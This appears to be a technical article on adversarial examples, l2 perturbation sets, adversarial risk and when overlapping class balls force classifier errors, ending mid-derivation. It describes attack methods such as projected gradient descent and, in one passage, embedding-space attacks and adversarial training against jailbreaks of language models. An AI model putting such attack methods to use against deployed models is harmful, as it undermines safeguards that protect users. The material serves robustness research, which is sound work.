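# Adversarial perturbation sets under the l2 norm, and what follows when the sets of different classes overlap

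## Adversarial examples, threat models and adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system err. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that had recognised the object now mislabels it. To analyse such attacks mathematically, researchers specify in advance how far the attacker may move each input. The simplest rule allows a distance of at most ε in any direction, so the altered input lies in a ball around the original. If the balls around two inputs of different classes overlap, an attacker can turn both inputs into the same altered input. A fixed classifier gives that altered input only one label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two originals. The choice of ε can therefore set a lower bound on the error of every classifier under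 attack.

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns one label from a finite list. The input is a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 brightness values. A labelled example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label. An adversarial example for (x, y) is an input x' that the attacker is allowed to substitute for x and for which h(x') differs from y. Some authors also require h to classify x correctly.

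Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, chose a wrong label, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that made the network output that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. One small network had a test error of 1.64% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square), a Euclidean distance of about 1.6 over 784 pixels, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero.

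A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of adversarial examples and a much faster attack. If a classifier computes something close to a weighted sum of its inputs, many tiny changes that all push the sum the same way add up to a large one, provided the input has enough coordinates. Their fast gradient sign method makes such changes in one step, shifting each pixel up or down by the same amount ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error of a shallow classifier to 99.9%. They also trained networks on the altered images, giving each the label of its original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in a single formula, in a tradition of robust optimisation that they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald.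 An inner maximisation finds the most damaging permitted change to each input, and an outer minimisation finds the model with the lowest loss under those changes. Most later theory starts from some version of this formula.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change. A claim that a classifier withstands attack means nothing without one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a proposed defence is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly warns that attack success rates are not directly comparable across different threat models.

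The attacker's goal may be any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular error (a targeted attack). For example, someone who writes malware wants a malicious program to pass as benign and gains nothing from the reverse mistake. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, on the old cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. The changes an attacker is permitted to make vary most. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range from changes that no human could detect, through any change that preserves the content, to any input.

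Overlap between classes depends on which changes the attacker may make. It concerns attacks made after training, when the model is fixed and the attacker alters its inputs. Corrupting the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem, and Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a defence against one need not protect against the other. The perturbation set N(x) contains every input that the attacker may substitute for x. In the basic case it is the closed ball of radius ε around x, where ε is the attacker's budget.

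A small ball may not describe any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automated copyright filter. Viewers do not mind odd cropping or a thick border, so the streamer has no reason to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited", but add that a system which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right, so the criticism mostly applies to good robustness scores, since a classifier that withstands every change within a small ball may still be easy to fool by cropping.

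### Distance in the l2 norm

The l2 norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l2 distance between two inputs is the norm of their difference. For example, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and x' = (0.3, 0.7, 0.7) could be the brightness of three pixels before and after an attack. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.09, so the distance is 0.3. This change exactly meets a budget of 0.3 and exceeds a budget of 0.25.

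The l2 budget applies to all the pixels together, so the attacker could have changed the first pixel by the full 0.3 and left the others alone. The max norm, which both Goodfellow's and Mądry's groups used, measures only the largest change to any single pixel (here 0.2), so every pixel can change by the full budget at once. Budgets in the two norms are therefore not interchangeable. On a 784-pixel image, a max-norm budget of 0.25 permits l2 distances of up to 0.25 × √784 = 7.

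### Adversarial risk

The 0-1 loss, written loss(h(x), y), is 0 when h(x) = y and 1 otherwise. The ordinary risk of a classifier is its expected 0-1 loss on a labelled example drawn at random from the data distribution, which is simply its probability of error. For the adversarial risk, each input gives way to the worst member of its perturbation set. In the form used by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, it is

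E[ max over x' in N(x) of loss(h(x'), y) ]

The innermost term, loss(h(x'), y), compares the classifier's output on the altered input x' with the label y of the original input x. If x is a picture of a cat, then "cat" remains the correct output for every x' in N(x), whatever x' looks like. This convention assumes that a small change does not alter the true class, which is reasonable for small ε but can fail for large ε. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that researchers have not agreed on a single definition, and some of the alternatives compare h(x') with the true class of x'. With the label held fixed, even a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary risk can have a positive adversarial risk.

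Under 0-1 loss, the maximum over N(x) is 0 if h outputs y on every point in the set, and 1 otherwise. This is much harder to achieve than correct classification under random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, about half were still classified correctly, even though the digits were hardly readable. Deliberately chosen changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel caused every digit to be misclassified.

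The expectation E averages over clean labelled examples, so adversarial risk measures how the classifier behaves near typical data. Its behaviour in regions that no perturbation set reaches does not affect the risk. An example that h already misclassifies also counts as an error, because the attacker can leave x unchanged. Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk.

The formula also determines the other two parts of the threat model. The maximum over all of N(x) corresponds to an attacker who knows h completely, has unlimited time to search, and accepts any wrong label. An attacker with less knowledge or a more specific goal can do no more damage if restricted to the same sets.

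### Who moves first

In the formula, the attacker sees h before choosing x'. Game theorists call a game with this order a Stackelberg game, and *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) treats adversarial training as one, rather than as a simultaneous game, in which neither side sees the other's choice.

The order can change the result a great deal. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives an example on the number line. Half of the time the input is 0 and its label is "minus". Otherwise the input is −1 or 1, with equal probability, and its label is "plus". The attacker may move any input by up to 1. One classifier, f1, outputs "plus" only to the left of −1/2, and another, f2, outputs "plus" only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies one of the two "plus" points and so has an ordinary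 risk of 1/4.

Suppose the defender commits to f1. The attacker moves 0 to −1, where f1 outputs "plus", and −1 to 0, where it outputs "minus", and leaves 1 alone, since f1 already misclassifies it. The adversarial risk is 1, and by symmetry it is also 1 for f2. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin between f1 and f2 after the attacker has acted, an attack on the input 0 works half of the time, and the risk falls to 3/4. If the attacker commits first, for example to always moving 0 to 1, the defender picks f1, which still labels the moved point correctly, and the risk drops to 1/2.

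Meunier and colleagues state that the value of the game when the attacker commits first never exceeds its value when the classifier commits first. Gilmer and colleagues explain this in practical terms. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of altered inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. The defender loses that advantage when the classifier commits first. This is also the natural order for a deployed product, since an attacker can study it at leisure.

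Enlarging the perturbation sets never lowers a classifier's adversarial risk, because the maximum over a larger N(x) is still taken over every point in the original set. Since each l2 ball contains its own center x, adversarial risk is at least as high as ordinary risk, and it never decreases as ε increases. Any lower bound on adversarial risk for l2 balls of radius ε also applies to an attacker who can make every change within the ball and others besides.

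### The risk of a model, the estimate from an attack, and the optimum

Papers report several different numbers as "robustness", and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what is possible. The three-pixel input from above shows how the first two differ. Suppose that x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) has the label A, and that a classifier adds the first pixel to twice the second, subtracts twice the third, and outputs A if the score is negative and B otherwise. The score of x is −0.6, so the classifier correctly outputs A. For a linear classifier, the l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the l2 norm of the weights. The weights here are (1, 2, −2), which have norm 3, so the boundary is 0.2 away from x.

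With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can raise the score by at most 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, to 0.15, which flips the output to B. The true adversarial loss on this example is therefore 1. A weaker attack that alters only one pixel at a time can raise the score by at most 0.5, to −0.1, so a tester who relied on it would record the example as safe. With a budget of 0.15, no attack can succeed, because no permitted change raises the score by more than 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. This calculation is a certificate, a proof that covers the whole perturbation set and does not depend on how well anyone searched for an attack.

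The exact adversarial risk of a neural network is usually intractable to compute, as Carlini and colleagues say, so testers run an attack instead. Every error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others. On a given set of examples, it therefore gives a lower bound on adversarial risk and an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Weak attacks can greatly underestimate adversarial risk. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested several published defences with stronger attacks under max-norm budgets. One defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fell from 75% accuracy to below 10%. Another, on the larger ImageNet collection, fell from 75% to zero. The network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its original 47%. Certificates, by contrast, bound the risk from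 above, and Zhao describes them as often conservative, since a method may fail to prove that a safe example is safe.

The optimal adversarial risk is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach for a given data distribution and given perturbation sets. It does not depend on a particular model, training method or attack. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls any minimiser of the adversarial classification risk an adversarial Bayes classifier. Every model's risk is at or above the optimum, so a certified upper bound on one model's risk is also an upper bound on the optimum. A successful attack on one model does not bound the optimum, since a better model may exist. But if the risk measured by an attack on some dataset is below the optimum for the same dataset and budget, the attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

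In the example of Meunier and colleagues, an attacker with a budget of 1 can move all three inputs, −1, 0 and 1, to the point 0. A fixed classifier must give that point one label. If the label is "minus", the classifier gets both "plus" inputs wrong after the attack, and they make up half of the distribution. If the label is "plus", it gets the "minus" input wrong, which makes up the other half. Every fixed classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2, and one that outputs "minus" everywhere attains this minimum. The classifiers f1 and f2 each have an adversarial risk of 1. The overlap makes half of that risk unavoidable, and a better classifier would avoid the other half.

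## How an l2 perturbation set is specified

To turn a budget into a definite set of inputs, a researcher has to fix the centre of the set, the norm, the range of valid inputs, and the representation in which to measure distance. For an image with d brightness values between 0 and 1, the usual choices give

N(x) = { x' in [0,1]^d : ‖x' − x‖₂ ≤ ε }

where ‖·‖₂ stands for the l2 norm. Papers often report only ε and leave the rest to convention. A wrong guess about the rest can put the radius off by a factor of four or more.

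### The centre

The centres are the training inputs during adversarial training and the test inputs during testing. A test set is only a sample of the centres that count towards the adversarial risk. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, attacks ImageNet models on 5,000 images drawn at random from a validation set of 50,000, because computationally intensive attacks on all 50,000 would be infeasible.

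A fixed centre also means that the attacker does not choose where to start. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between attackers who must alter an example drawn from the data distribution and attackers who pick their own starting point. A spammer with one particular message to deliver belongs to the first group, and balls around data points model only this group. A spammer who wants to get any advertisement through can start wherever the filter is weakest. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a starting point makes sense at all for someone who puts on a mask to fool a face-recognition system, unless the system saw the face before the disguise.

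### Staying inside the ball and the pixel range

In *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack algorithms, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write the altered input as x + δ and require it to lie in [0,1]^d, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. The shape of the set therefore depends on the image. A mid-grey pixel can become darker or brighter, but a black one can only become brighter. If every pixel is either black or white, each can change in only one direction, and for ε up to 1 only 1/2^d of the ball's volume remains.

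Many attacks search this set by projected gradient descent (PGD). The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and offers no direction to follow, so the attack uses a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. It takes a step in the direction that increases this loss fastest, moves the result back into the set if the step has left it, and repeats. Moving back takes two operations:

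1. Compute the length of δ. If it exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which pulls the point straight back towards x until it touches the surface of the ball.
2. Replace every value of x + δ below 0 by 0 and every value above 1 by 1.

For the same three-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and a budget of 0.3, suppose a step gives δ = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The length of δ is 0.6, twice the budget, so the first operation halves it to (0.1, 0.2, 0.2). The altered image is then (0.3, 0.7, 1.1), and the second operation cuts the last value to 1, leaving (0.3, 0.7, 1.0).

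Cutting values to the pixel range can never push the point out of the ball. Each value of x already lies between 0 and 1, so the cut can only bring a value of x' closer to the matching value of x. In the example, the distance from x shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.245. The result is in the set, but the member nearest to the point the step reached is about (0.326, 0.753, 1.0), which is the full 0.3 from x. A one-step attack loses some strength this way, while an attack with many steps can recover most of it by changing the other pixels further. Under the max norm, a pixel-by-pixel cut gives the nearest point exactly, because both limits apply to each pixel separately.

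### Converting between norms and scales

How much an l2 budget lets an attacker change each value depends on how many values the input has. A CIFAR-10 colour image has 32 × 32 pixels with three brightness values each, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072 and √d ≈ 55.4. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.5 evenly changes each value by 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.0090. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and on that scale the change is about 2.3 steps, or 2.3/255. If the attacker spreads the budget unevenly, the root-mean-square change is still 2.3/255.

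For the max norm, which papers write as l∞, the general relation is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞

The usual max-norm budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Changing all 3072 values by that amount gives an l2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the l2 budget of 0.5. Neither set contains the other, because an l2 attacker can change one value by 0.5, far more than 8/255, but can change only 254 values by the full 8/255. A bound for one set therefore does not directly apply to the other. Comparing them requires shrinking the l2 ball to radius 8/255, where it fits inside the max-norm set, or enlarging it to radius 1.74, where it covers that set.

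Rescaling the pixels rescales the budget, so 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Many networks first subtract the average brightness from each value and divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction leaves distances unchanged, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies every distance by four, so a budget of 0.5 becomes 2.0. A tester who forgets this and applies 0.5 to the standardised values is using a pixel budget of 0.125. In an example model from the documentation of the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues divide the three colour channels by 0.2471, 0.2435 and 0.2616. Because these values differ slightly, a ball in pixel space becomes slightly flattened. The division happens inside the classifier, so an attack from outside still works on pixels between 0 and 1 and the budget needs no conversion.

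Resolution has a similar effect. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over those values changes each by only 0.33/255. Matching the root-mean-square change of 2.3/255 on the small image would take a budget of 3.5. The ImageNet ranking by Croce and colleagues admits models with different input sizes, so it uses one max-norm budget of 4/255 for all of them, because the max norm limits each value independently. An l2 ranking would have to use a single resolution or let ε grow with √d.

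Rounding causes smaller discrepancies. Several entries on the public leaderboard RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) used a max-norm budget of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of the specified 8/255.

### Budgets for each part of an input

Some authors divide the input into parts and give each part a budget of its own. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as one item in a sequence. In their analysis of adversarial training for such networks, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, write the input as M patches x₁, ..., x_M and allow every altered input that satisfies

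‖x'_m − x_m‖₂ ≤ ε for every m from 1 to M

If the attacker uses the full budget on each of the M patches, the squared changes add up to M × ε², so the whole input moves by √M × ε. The synthetic data in the experiments have 16 patches of 1,024 numbers each, so the whole input can move by 4ε. The attack takes 20 steps of length 0.2ε in each patch and projects a patch back onto its own ball whenever it leaves that ball, regardless of the other patches.

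The set contains the l2 ball of radius ε around the whole input and fits inside the ball of radius √M × ε. With a single patch it is the l2 ball of radius ε, and with one number per patch it is the max-norm set. Whether an attacker gains from having this set instead of the smaller ball depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues put all the information about the class into the first patch and fill the others with random noise. An attacker can move the first patch by ε in either set, so the budgets for the other 15 patches help only if the model also uses the noise. The paper's result on how large ε may be before every classifier fails belongs with the other results on continuous distributions.

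The paper also extends its analysis to budgets in other norms. For p ≥ 2, the lp norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes) satisfies ‖δ‖p ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) × ‖δ‖p. Zhang and colleagues print the inequality with the two norms exchanged, but they correctly conclude that an lp budget corresponds to an l2 budget larger by a factor of at most d^(1/2 − 1/p). For the max norm (p = ∞), this bound is √d.

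### Sets around embeddings

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Words can't change by amounts like 0.01, so a ball around a text has no direct meaning. But the model first maps each token to a vector, called its embedding, and researchers can define balls around those vectors.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes such a set for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each ordinary token gets its own l2 ball, whose radius is 0.05, 0.075 or 0.10 times the average embedding length in the current batch. A ten-step attack starts from a random point, moves the embeddings to raise the model's next-token prediction error, and projects each one back onto its ball after every step. The attack leaves the special token untouched and acts before the model adds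 information about word order. As with image patches, the per-token budgets accumulate, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens can move by up to 32 times the radius.

Because this radius is a fraction of the average embedding length, it does not depend on the units of the embedding table. A radius of 0.10 lets each vector move by up to a tenth of the average length, but this does not correspond to a set number of changed words. Almost none of the points in the ball are token embeddings, so an attacker who can only type text cannot produce most of them. Replacing a word with a synonym, meanwhile, may well move the embedding outside the ball. A proof of robustness on the ball would therefore protect against a typed attack only if the ball contained the embeddings of the altered text.

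Training on such sets still seems to help against typed attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study why it protects models against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to elicit output that a model's developers tried to prevent. They prove a bound on the error under attack that decreases as the training radius in embedding space grows. The proof concerns simplified (linear) transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and it does not include a rule for converting a radius into a number of edited words.

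Some of this work also uses a ball of probability distributions, which is easy to mistake for a perturbation set. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on training with perturbed embeddings and adds a ball around the training distribution. The radius of this ball limits how far the method may shift weight between examples to concentrate training on the harder ones, and does not affect how far any single input can move.

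The same construction works at any later layer of a network, where the set contains every vector within ε of the activations that an input produces. Some of these vectors may correspond to no input. For images, a bound on how much the network stretches distances lets one translate such a radius back into pixels. A network is L-Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that if the embedding network is L-Lipschitz near x, and the classifier on top of it withstands every change of length ε in the embedding, then the whole model withstands every pixel change of length ε/L. With L = 10, an embedding radius of 0.5 guarantees a pixel radius of 0.05. Without such a bound, a tiny pixel change can cause an arbitrarily large change in the embedding,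 so the embedding radius guarantees nothing about pixels. Khan et al. encourage the Lipschitz property by penalising violations at randomly sampled points, so they call the robustness they report empirical rather than certified.

### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

An attack can use the set in two ways. Cinà and colleagues call them fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the point in N(x) with the highest loss. A minimum-norm attack has no ε. It keeps the pixel range but solves

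minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to h(x + δ) ≠ y

The linear classifier from the previous section has a boundary 0.2 away from the three-pixel image. A fixed-budget attack reports failure at ε = 0.15 and success at ε = 0.25. An ideal minimum-norm attack instead returns the image (0.267, 0.633, 0.767) and the distance 0.2, which determines both of those results.

The original attack of Szegedy and colleagues sought the smallest change, while the fast gradient sign method uses a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Khan and colleagues describe two later minimum-norm methods. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current point, steps to the boundary implied by that approximation, and repeats. The attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a measure of how strongly the model still predicts the correct class.

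One run of a minimum-norm attack gives an estimate of robust accuracy for every budget. If each test example has a smallest successful perturbation, the robust accuracy at ε is the share of examples for which that perturbation is larger than ε. Plotted against ε, this share forms a curve that starts at the ordinary accuracy. A fixed-budget test gives a single point on the curve. Some papers report only the median perturbation, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, which is also a single point.

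An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the curve can be too high but never too low. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of attacks under a common limit on the number of model evaluations. They found five programming errors, and implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Their reference curve uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each example. They score each attack by how close the area under its curve is to the area under the reference curve.

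A minimum-norm attack can also be used in a fixed-budget test, where it succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. AutoAttack, the standard test in RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence, one of which minimises the norm. Each attack runs only on the examples where the earlier ones failed.

### Customary l2 budgets

The usual budget for l2 attacks on small colour images is 0.5. Croce and colleagues give this budget for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), though the documentation of their software lists l2 models only for CIFAR-10. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks models by their resistance to several kinds of attack, includes models trained with l2 budgets of 0.5 or 128/255 (0.502). In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) use 0.5 on both CIFAR collections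 and 1 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The root-mean-square changes below follow from the image sizes.

| Dataset | l2 budget | Pixel scale | Root-mean-square change per value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2.3/255 | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 or 128/255 | 0 to 1 | 2.3/255 | *MultiRobustBench* |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2.3/255 | Croce and colleagues; Dai and colleagues |
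| ImageNette | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.66/255 if images are 224 × 224 | Dai and colleagues |
| ImageNet | none (max norm only, 4/255) | 0 to 1 | up to 4/255 | Croce and colleagues |

The ImageNette budget is twice the CIFAR budget, but it is spread over a 224 by 224 image, so it allows less than a third as much change per value. MNIST has no comparable standard budget. Khan and colleagues cite a comparison of certified classifiers on MNIST that uses an l2 budget of 1.58. For 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, this is a root-mean-square change of about 14/255, six times the CIFAR figure.

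Even careful papers sometimes name the wrong norm. Dai and colleagues state a budget of 8/255 "for l2 attacks", but they must mean the max norm. An l2 budget of 8/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, would change each value by only about a seventh of one brightness step.

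## When the perturbation sets of two classes intersect

In the number-line example, the attacker could move inputs of both classes to the same point, and this alone put a lower bound on the risk of every fixed classifier. For l2 balls, whether an attacker can do this to two images depends only on the distance between them.

### The 2ε condition

Two closed balls of radius ε around x₁ and x₂ share a point exactly when

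‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ ≤ 2ε

Suppose some point x' lies in both balls. Then x' is at most ε from each of the centres x₁ and x₂, so by the triangle inequality the centres are at most 2ε apart. Conversely, suppose the centres are at most 2ε apart. The midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 is half that distance from each centre, which is at most ε, so m lies in both balls.

The three-pixel images (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.9, 0.5) differ by 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4, so the l2 distance between them is 0.6. Their midpoint, (0.3, 0.7, 0.7), is 0.3 away from both. The balls around the two images therefore intersect at a budget of 0.3 or more, but not at 0.25.

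Limiting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 makes the perturbation sets smaller, but it never separates two balls that intersect. Each pixel value in the midpoint of two valid images is the average of two values between 0 and 1, so the midpoint is also a valid image. If an attacker must save the result in whole brightness steps, some of the midpoint's values may have to be rounded, so the two images may need to be slightly closer. The proof also works for the max norm, since it uses only the triangle inequality and the midpoint.

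### Why one shared point forces an error

Suppose x₁ has label A, x₂ has label B, and m lies in both perturbation sets. A hard classifier outputs only one label for m, so it must misclassify at least one of the two examples when each is perturbed to m. Bhagoji and colleagues call such a pair "adversarially indistinguishable". To find these pairs in real data, they compute the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, and select the pairs at most 2ε apart.

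The argument requires only that the classifier give one output per input, so a larger network or more training data cannot help. The designer can only choose which example to leave vulnerable. For instance, a classifier that outputs A on the ball around x₁ and B everywhere else withstands every attack on x₁ but not every attack on x₂.

A soft classifier cannot avoid this error either. If it outputs A at m with probability p, it outputs B there with probability at most 1 − p. Its chance of error on m is then 1 − p if the original was x₁ and at least p if the original was x₂. These add up to at least 1, so randomising can split the error between the two examples but cannot reduce the total below 1.

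Overlap between perturbation sets of the same class doesn't force any errors. The balls around a thousand cat photographs may all share a point, and a classifier that outputs "cat" there is correct for all of them. Only distances between examples with different labels matter. The number of errors a classifier must make on a whole dataset also depends on how many conflicts involve the same example, which the next section works out.

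### A perfect classifier for separated classes

If a dataset contains no conflicts, the balls of one class never intersect the balls of another. A classifier could then output the class of whichever balls contain the input, and any class elsewhere, for a robust accuracy of 1 on the dataset. It is not obvious that a neural network can also achieve this, because the scores it computes change continuously with the input.

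Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that they can. Let X_i be the set of all inputs that can occur with the label i. The data are r-separated if every point of X_i is at least 2r away from every point of X_j, for any two different classes i and j. Write dist(x, X_i) for the distance from x to the nearest member of X_i, and give each class the score

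f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r

The classifier outputs the class with the smallest score. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving the input by a distance s changes its distance to each member of X_i by at most s. The distance to the nearest member therefore also changes by at most s, and the score by at most s/r. In other words, each score is 1/r-Lipschitz.
2. At an unaltered input x with the label y, the score f_y(x) is 0, because x itself belongs to X_y. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2.
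3. An attacker with budget r can change each score by at most 1. At the altered input x', the correct class has a score of at most 1 and every other class has a score of at least 1.

The correct class's score is never higher than any other class's, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifier has a robust accuracy of 1 at ε = r. The proof uses distances only in its first two steps. Any scores, including those of a network, give the same result if they are 1/r-Lipschitz around x and favour the correct class by at least 2.

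The theorem requires knowledge of every possible input, but a learner has only a sample. As Yang and colleagues point out, their classifier resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, which outputs the label of the closest training example, but the two differ on any finite sample. Suppose a new input of class A is 2r away from the closest training example of class B and 3r away from the closest one of class A. The nearest-neighbour rule outputs B even without an attack, although the input's distance to the full set X_A is zero. A gap between the classes in a dataset also does not prove that the underlying distribution has one, since rarer examples may lie closer together.

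Even for a finite dataset, a robust network may have to be large. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, construct a network that outputs the correct label everywhere in the balls of radius ε around N training examples, for any ε below r, half the smallest distance between classes. In d dimensions, the network has d + 6 units per layer and depth at most proportional to N × d × log₂(d/(1 − ε/r)). This bound grows without limit as ε approaches r, but slowly. For d = 3072, the logarithm is about 12.6 when ε is half of r and about 21.6 when ε is 99.9% of r.

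Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count parameters instead. Without robustness, roughly √N parameters suffice to fit any N examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The same number suffices for robust fitting when ε/r is at most 1/(5N√d). For 50,000 CIFAR-sized images that is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, far too small to matter in practice. For larger radii, they construct a dataset that requires at least (ε/r)² × min(N − 1, d) units in the first hidden layer. With d = 3072 and more examples than dimensions, this is at least 768 units at ε/r = 0.5 and close to 3072 as the balls approach each other. These are worst-case figures, and a collection of photographs may be easier to fit.

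Even when the classes are separated enough for a robust classifier to exist, finding one can also take far more training examples than finding an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers distributions that some linear classifier gets entirely right at radius r. For every learning algorithm, there is such a distribution on which the expected adversarial risk after n examples is at least proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions. Doubling d can therefore double the number of examples needed for robustness, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on d.

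### When the balls just touch

Yang and colleagues claim robustness up to and including r for classes at least 2r apart, but their theorem fails when two examples with different labels are exactly 2r apart. Their proof ends with a weak inequality, which allows the correct class and a wrong one to both have a score of exactly 1 at a distance of r from x. This tie occurs at the midpoint between the two examples, and no tie-breaking rule can give the correct label for both. The theorem holds if the distance is strictly greater than 2r or the budget is strictly less than r. Egosi and colleagues, who also use closed balls, accordingly require a radius strictly below half the distance.

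García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, give an example in which a single shared point changes the optimal adversarial risk. Two inputs with different labels each occur half of the time, and the budget ε is exactly half the distance between them. The optimal risk is 1/2 with closed balls, which share the midpoint, and 0 with open balls, which leave out the surface and so don't intersect. At every other positive budget, open and closed balls give the same optimal risk. For general distributions, García Trillos and colleagues prove that the two optimal risks differ for at most countably many values of ε. In a finite dataset with two classes, these values can only be half the distances between examples with different labels.

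Even if the balls are open, a continuous function cannot output the exact label, for example 0 or 1, throughout two touching balls of different classes. As Kim and colleagues note, continuity would force the function to output each ball's label on its surface too, so it would need two different labels where the surfaces touch. Scores that a final step rounds to a label avoid this problem, because they can be equal at the touching point as long as they favour the correct class inside each ball.

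The exact tie can also be harmless when the changes are random. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when they add uniformly distributed noise to its test inputs. They set the largest noise distance to r, half the smallest distance between classes, and argue that any loss from noise up to that distance is avoidable. Their condition, ε ≤ r, includes the boundary. This is correct for their test because random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on the touching point, but an attacker would choose that point deliberately.

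### The volume of the overlap does not matter

Two circles of equal radius whose centres are one radius apart share about 39% of their area, but in high dimensions, balls arranged the same way share almost none of their volume. If two balls of radius ε in d dimensions have centres ε apart, the plane halfway between the centres divides the shared region into two equal caps. Each cap consists of the points of one ball that lie at least ε/2 from its centre in the direction of the other centre.

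Let u be the vector of length 1 in that direction, and measure a point z of the cap from the centre of its ball. Then ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε and z·u ≥ tε, so

‖z − tεu‖₂² = ‖z‖₂² − 2tε(z·u) + t²ε² ≤ (1 − t²)ε²

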